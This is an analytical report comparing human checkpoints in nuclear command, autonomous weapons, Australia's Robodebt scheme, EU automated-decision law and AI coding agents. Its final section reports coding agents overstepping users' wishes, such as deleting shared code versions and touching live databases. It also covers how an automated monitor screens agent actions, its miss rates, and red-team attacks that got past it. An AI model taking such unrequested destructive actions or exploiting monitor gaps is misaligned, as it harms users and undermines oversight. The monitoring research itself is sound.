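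American false alarms are better documented, because a Senate report examined them in 1980. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning system, which displayed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the number of incoming missiles on the screens change erratically. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

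### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

By 1985 the Soviet Union had a partly automatic system for retaliation, called Perimeter and often nicknamed the Dead Hand. The best-documented part is a rocket that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to missiles after an attack had cut normal communications. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that Perimeter was still on duty.

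Outsiders know less about what would trigger it, and rely mostly on accounts from retired officers and designers. According to Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, Soviet leaders would have had to switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the general staff, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. Some reports say designers also considered a version with no officers, but there is no solid evidence that anyone built it.

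If Yarynich's account is right, Perimeter still had a human checkpoint and may have made waiting safer. Leaders who trust that someone will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that the United States develop an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response, following decisions that people had made in advance. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are reducing the time a president has to detect an attack, decide and give orders, and that the existing system might become too slow to allow a considered decision. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

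The concern behind the proposal is serious. A president who has six minutes and a briefing based on machine data may approve a launch without understanding much. Deterrence could also fail if an enemy thought a surprise attack would kill the president before any launch order went out.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied that the idea should remain dead, and there are good reasons to agree. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea, so it doesn't have to respond to an attack within minutes. The president can also give other people launch authority in advance in case he or she dies. President Eisenhower gave some commanders limited authority of this kind in the 1950s. An AI system would have no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy could try to deceive it.

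Small error rates also add up. If an automatic system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

People make mistakes too, but an officer who distrusts an alarm can wait and call someone. The proposal found little support even inside the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted to use AI almost everywhere else, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the exception.

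### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Their short statement included no means of enforcement or inspection. A month later, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

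A firm legal ban has taken longer. Four members of Congress from both parties sought one in 2023. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft of the annual defence bill a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had still only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

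The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, on 1 December 2025. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider objection to global rules on AI. The US delegation had said that another resolution on military AI could lead to centralised control over a critical technology.

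The United States had affirmed human control over nuclear weapons use with China only a year earlier, so its vote against the resolution was not a vote for automatic launch. But the resolution covers much more than the final decision, and AI is already used in the steps before it. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces described AI as integral to his command's mission because it helps to analyse large amounts of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Kimball warned that faster processing could weaken human oversight of both the decisions and the plans behind them. A president could keep the sole power to launch but depend on a machine for the reasons. The checkpoint would still be human-paced, but humans could no longer follow the reasoning behind the decision.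 Officers caught the errors in 1979 and 1980 because they could check the sensors themselves instead of relying on the display.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule for conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive neither requires a human to control each weapon nor bans fully autonomous ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though news reports often say otherwise.

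The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or specific group of targets, and the weapon may steer itself to them. With a human-supervised weapon, the machine selects targets and an operator can stop it. Once someone has activated it, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

US policy requires all autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting. A commander can satisfy the rule by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each target.

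The directive does contain a human-paced checkpoint, but it comes long before a battle. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. One review can cover thousands of weapons, so it takes little time per shot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, and since the 2026 defence law the Pentagon has had to tell Congress when this happens.

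It is unclear how many weapons, if any, this review has stopped. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon of this kind, or that the exemptions were broad. For example, some defensive weapons with a human supervisor are exempt.

The Senate committee's 2026 draft would turn much of the directive into law and define human judgment more precisely. Operators would need a way to intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and by early December the Pentagon had set near-term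 deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### How jamming and speed favour autonomy

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a warship in under seven seconds, which is too little time for a person to study each target. Since the 1980s, American ships have carried guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves, so the crew decides whether to switch the guns on instead of whether to take each shot.

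Many small attack drones need a pilot who watches live video and steers by radio, and jamming can break that link just before the drone reaches its target. In Ukraine, one response has been software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the last stretch. Another is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone for several kilometres. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact.

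These solutions suggest that jamming doesn't by itself force armies to give up human target selection. But cables add weight, limit range and can snag. A drone searching for moving vehicles beyond the range of any link has to find its own target or return without attacking.

Removing human approval of each strike saves little labour. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone strikes a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one. That is about 83 hours of work, or roughly ten people on eight-hour shifts. Piloting each drone for half an hour would take 625 people on the same shifts. Most of the labour saving therefore comes from automating the flying, which an army could do while a person still picks the target. Approval becomes a greater burden when it requires a working link at the moment of attack.

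Fear of rivals adds to the pressure to build autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said they may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if competitors do. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

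### The 2026 talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting these negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding agreement midway through the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

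The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining in the final hours in detail. The account comes from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an agreement that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

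States agreed to keep working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons until 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might fall short. Supporters of a treaty could still seek one in another forum, but it would not bind states that refused to join, including some of the main developers of these weapons.

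### Why the two cases differ

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, including many in the country that fired first, so leaders have a selfish reason to keep a careful person in charge. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle may kill civilians, yet the army that sent it may lose nothing but the drone. Most of the harm falls on other people, as it does when a bank wrongly refuses a loan.

The number of decisions also matters. A nuclear state might face a launch decision once in decades, so it can keep officers who train for years and almost never act. An army at war attacks targets every hour and can lose ground if each attack is slightly delayed.

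Verification is a weaker explanation, because it is difficult in both cases. Under New START, which expired in 2026, the United States and Russia could count each other's long-range missiles and warheads, but no inspector could confirm that a human would make the launch decision. Drones are no easier to verify, since new software can replace a drone's human operator overnight. The two cases differ more in how much a state needs to verify. A country whose submarines can survive an attack gains little by automating its launch decision, even if its rival does so. An army that requires a radio link between its drones and human operators may lose to one that doesn't, so it has more reason to demand proof before it accepts a limit.

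Nuclear rivals also benefit from each other's safeguards. An unauthorised Soviet launch, for example, would have been a disaster for Americans too. In 1962 a US official publicly described the new coded locks, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them. In a 1971 agreement, both governments promised to maintain and improve their protections against accidental or unauthorised use. Armies fighting each other with drones share some interest in avoiding accidents, but each also gains when the other's drones fail.

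The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove that these safeguards worked. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would still have been 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 9%. Deterrence, leaders' fear of nuclear war and luck could also explain the record. The false alarms are more direct evidence that human checks can catch machine errors, but we can't infer from them how often war would have followed without those checks.

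Nuclear launch is evidence against the claim that military competition removes every human checkpoint, because states kept the launch decision in human hands for decades without a treaty requiring it. However, they gave up little by doing so once submarines made waiting safer. The claim fits conventional weapons better. People are moving from approving each target to deciding which weapons to switch on and where, and states that expect to gain from autonomy have so far blocked binding limits.

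## Human review of automated government and credit decisions

Unlike an army at war, Australia's welfare department had no rival pressing it to automate, yet it removed a human check that had protected people from false debts. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits. Because its mistakes fell on current and former recipients, the department faced few consequences for years.

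### The check that Robodebt removed

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight. The department compared those reports with income figures from the tax office and found about 300,000 likely overpayments a year. A mismatch didn't prove that someone owed money, so a compliance officer had to investigate.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how this worked. The officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, wrote to the employer for payroll records. The officer then entered the earnings fortnight by fortnight to see whether there was a debt. Guidelines allowed officers to spread a yearly income evenly across the fortnights only after they had tried every other way to get the real figures.

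Human review was slow, so the department investigated only the 20,000 or so riskiest cases each year. The checkpoint therefore cost the government money, because some genuine overpayments among the other 280,000 were never recovered.

In July 2015 the department stopped asking employers for records. Officers still calculated each debt by hand, but used averaged income if a person didn't reply or left gaps. In 2016 software took over most of the process. It notified people of the mismatch and, if they didn't respond, averaged their income, calculated a debt and sent the bill. The department planned about 783,000 of these reviews for 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old number. In the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

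So the department stopped requiring the evidence a year before it removed officers from the process. In late 2015, an officer still had time to decide, but often had only a yearly total to look at.

### How averaging created false debts

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which a yearly total doesn't show. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $200 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

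A student claims the benefit for the 20 fortnights of term, when she earns nothing. In the other six fortnights she works full-time for $1,300 a fortnight and claims nothing. She correctly receives $10,000 in benefits. But her first shift was in July and her last was the following June, so her employer reports $7,800 for a single period covering the whole tax year. Glenn gives holiday jobs as an example of how employers' dates can mislead in this way.

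Averaging turns $7,800 over 26 fortnights into $300 a fortnight. The system now assumes that she earned $300 in every fortnight of term, which is $100 over the limit, and that she was overpaid by $50 each time:

20 × 0.5 × (7,800/26 − 200) = $1,000

She owes nothing but receives a bill for $1,000, and the department could add a 10% recovery fee. Someone who really earned $300 every fortnight and hid it would correctly receive the same bill. Their payslips would quickly show which of them owed the money.

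Averaging could also favour the person, but some errors were large. Glenn describes a woman, Ms C, who worked casually for several employers while studying. The system calculated that she owed $4,386.09, which a manual reassessment reduced to $507.55. By then a debt collection agency had demanded the full amount, and she told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress.

The department had good reason to expect this. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers also advised that year that averaging might not be lawful.

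### How the scheme survived criticism

In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the responsible minister restored a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. But over the next three financial years the department still used averaging in between 52% and 66% of debts, and the person doing the manual step lacked the evidence that had made the old check useful.

Outside oversight failed too. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had, and the government used his report to defend the scheme. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office and withheld the 2014 legal advice from it.

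The government stopped raising debts based solely on income averages in November 2019, after two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised against the practice. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

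Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the automated welfare debt program "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That explains the scale of the harm, since manual review, at 20,000 investigations a year, could never have produced so many false debts. But keeping the officers would not have been enough to prevent false debts, because the switch to income averaging began while they were still doing the calculations.

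The government never made the savings it expected. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier $112 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The article puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The lawsuits shifted much of the loss back to the government, but the last of the compensation came more than six years after averaging ended, long after the ministers who had wanted savings in 2015 had left those posts.

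Competition can't explain why the department removed the check. The royal commission described a strong drive for budget savings and intense pressure on public servants to deliver them. If ministers' pursuit of votes counted as competition, so would nearly every government decision.

### The right to a human decision in Europe

European law gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These would normally include refusing a loan or stopping a benefit, but not recommending a film.

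Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article bans such decisions in principle, even if no one invokes it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that allows automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

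An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can have someone with the authority to change the outcome consider each case before a decision takes effect, which is a human-paced checkpoint. Or it can use an exception and offer a review afterwards, in which case a refusal takes effect at once and a person looks at it only if the applicant asks.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a bank could pay a clerk to approve whatever the computer recommends. EU regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a clerk agrees with the computer or never looks at the case.

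### When a score is the decision

A German case tested the limits of this loophole. A woman known in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply, because it only calculated a probability and the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the translation quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The German court had said that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

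Under the ruling, the test is what actually determines the result, even if a person takes the final step, so a nominal human check is much less useful as a legal defence. But the court set no threshold for "strongly". If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, its staff may be copying the score, or may have looked carefully and usually agreed with it. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what else the staff examined and what happened in the other 2% of cases. The court also left it to the German judges to decide whether a national exception allowed the scoring.

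In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that it presented partly as a way to make European firms more competitive. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the package would have changed Article 22 so that it was no longer a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that member states' governments appeared to have dropped this change from their draft by March 2026.

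The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. For most decisions, the human check now comes after the decision instead of before it.

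### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the machine. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the overseer must be able to:

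- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

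None of this requires a decision to wait for a person's approval. A bank could let its system refuse thousands of loans an hour while a trained employee watches for problems. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. Robodebt shows the risk of relying on the power to intervene, because it ran for four years even though senior officials could have stopped it on any day.

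These duties were to apply to credit and benefits systems from August 2026. The Council of the EU adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

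### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All these rules assume that people can tell when a machine is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and found little support for that assumption. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green also pointed to reviewers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads.

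Reviewers can also make good decisions worse. Suppose a system gets a fraction *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a fraction *h* of those mistakes but wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*he* > *f*(1 − *e*)

If an automated system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who catches half the mistakes fixes 25. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 38 new mistakes. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Counting mistakes isn't always the right test, though. If a false debt does far more harm than an uncollected one, a reviewer who cancels too many debts may still be worth having.

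In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't. In a 2023 study of American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

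Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there answer calls about possible child neglect and use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could form their own view of each case from the caller's account and the family's records.

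Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found similar results in a larger 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI on their own, perhaps because they could then better judge when to trust it.

Independent evidence seems to matter more than the presence of a reviewer. Australia's old compliance officers had payroll records, which the tax data couldn't supply. A loan officer who sees only an applicant's score cannot tell if it is wrong, however much time the bank allows. People who approve an AI coding agent's commands have the same problem. Useful review is therefore expensive, because someone has to collect the evidence.

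### Responsibility and the right to appeal

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. A named official has to answer for a decision and can listen to circumstances that no form covers. An appeal also lets the person affected introduce new evidence, which finally reduced Ms C's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision. It also recommended that the government publish the rules its systems use and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

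But holding a reviewer responsible is only fair if the reviewer has real power over the result. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the assumption that human review of the output keeps accountability intact. An employee with two minutes per case may take the blame for a system that somebody else chose. Green would put more of the burden on the agency, which would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that any planned human oversight works, then win public approval before using it.

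Appeals also help only the people who make them. In a 2015 trial of the Robodebt approach, about 2% of people appealed, which the department recorded as lower than usual. Of the first eight appeals that reviewers finished, seven led to a change, though most changes were small. A low appeal rate may mean that decisions are right, or that people are confused, frightened or unaware that they can appeal.

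Even successful appeals didn't stop the Robodebt scheme. A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that income averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, which would have put the question before a higher authority, and went on averaging other people's incomes for more than two years. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes. An appeal system could do more if agencies had to publish rulings and apply them to everyone in the same position.

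Robodebt is poor evidence for the competition view, since an agency with no competitors dropped the human check to save money and lost money instead. That view has more support in lending, where banks compete to give quick answers, and in Britain's move to allow more automated decisions with review only afterwards. Those who think people can choose whether to keep human checks can cite Article 22, which has required human involvement in many decisions across a whole market since 2018. But Australian officials also made a choice when they removed their check in 2015.

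## AI coding agents: from human approval to automated checks

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. When a developer asks it to fix a bug on a payment page, for example, the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands to test the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic says people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

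Until August 2026, Claude Code by default waited for the user's approval before changing a file or running a command. On several plans, an automated check now makes most of those decisions. As with Robodebt, the human check had weakened before software replaced it, but this time the organisation responsible published figures on how well the people and the software performed.

### What the prompts asked people to decide

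Claude Code's old default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", required approval for every file change and every command in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. The user could approve the action, reject it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. The agent did nothing more until the user answered. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of five coding agents, four of which wait for an answer without any time limit. A permission prompt was therefore a stricter checkpoint than a trading halt, which ends on a timer.

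The prompts existed because an agent can do damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted other versions of the code from a shared server. Another tried to change a live database.

Claude Code's prompts displayed the command itself. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this gives technical users something to judge but usually doesn't help anyone else. Even a programmer may learn little from the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but its effect depends on the code in the script. In 105 of the 290 incident reports the paper examined, problems with user review contributed to the incident. In 80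 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. A few reports involved both problems.

A user could thus read every word of a prompt and still not know what would happen after clicking "approve".

### How people answered

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates don't by themselves show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless and useful.

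Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. About half of the command-line version's users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

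For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a decline known as approval fatigue, and some of the others may have done so without noticing or admitting it. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

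About three-quarters of the same people still checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and more than half would never give it full control of the machine. They were saving their attention for requests that looked serious, so they could miss a serious one that looked routine.

People tend to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users in an earlier Anthropic study let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users did so more often but also interrupted the agent more, although The Decoder thought the increase in interruptions was small. Experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which Bainbridge thought people do badly when almost nothing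 goes wrong.

### How the automated check decides

Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, as an optional preview in March 2026. It allows some actions without examining them, including reading files and editing files inside the project, because developers can review and undo those edits later. A second AI model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. It compares each one with the user's request and with more than twenty rules, such as those against destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or turning off security logs.

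The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the model into allowing something harmful. Human reviewers don't usually get this protection. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that an approval request show the tool's own warning above the agent's description, because a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation.

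The check works in two stages. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured the results on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
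| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history.

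When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Manual approvals return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so work usually continues without waiting for a person.

In March, Anthropic said auto mode was mainly for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, and that it could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later on the same three plans.

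### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic justified the new default mainly with an experiment. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which part of their behaviour it measured. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

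The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that the check allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

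The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, or about 5%. Asking them to approve every command that passed the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to only 89.6%, and would have brought back nearly all the approval prompts.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

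Anthropic designed the study and had a product to promote, which is a reason to be cautious about such a lopsided result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not delete their own code or get them into trouble with an employer, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, so the check may do worse on borderline ones, as the March figures suggest.

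But only a very large bias would reverse the result. Even if developers with something at stake were four times as likely as these testers to reject dangerous commands, they would stop only about 54% of them.

### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to the use of their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

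This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. For example, if the safety systems tend to flag a session when the check blocks something, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which a block had already prevented the harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures therefore can't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary sessions.

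Two outside companies tested the check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its automated reviewer, succeeded 5.83% of the time. But attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without any check, so the test shows a difference between the underlying models and provides almost no evidence about the value of auto mode. OpenAI had also updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

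### What the waiting cost

At businesses that adopted auto mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) than those who kept the approval prompts. Equivalently, those who kept the prompts submitted 20% fewer. If the prompts caused this difference, that would be a large reduction in output from a single checkpoint. But Anthropic did not assign people to the two groups, and early adopters may already have been the most productive developers. Pull requests also vary in size and usefulness. And the 20% is a difference in the amount of work at one time, so it does not compound every year as a loss of growth would.

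Answering approval prompts takes less time than people might expect. In an experiment by Ting Yan, participants took about eight seconds to answer each plain-language prompt. At that rate, a developer answering a hundred prompts a day would spend about 13 minutes on them. More time is lost when the agent stops for approval on its second step while the developer is in a meeting or asleep.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Yet the agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Without that waiting, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time.

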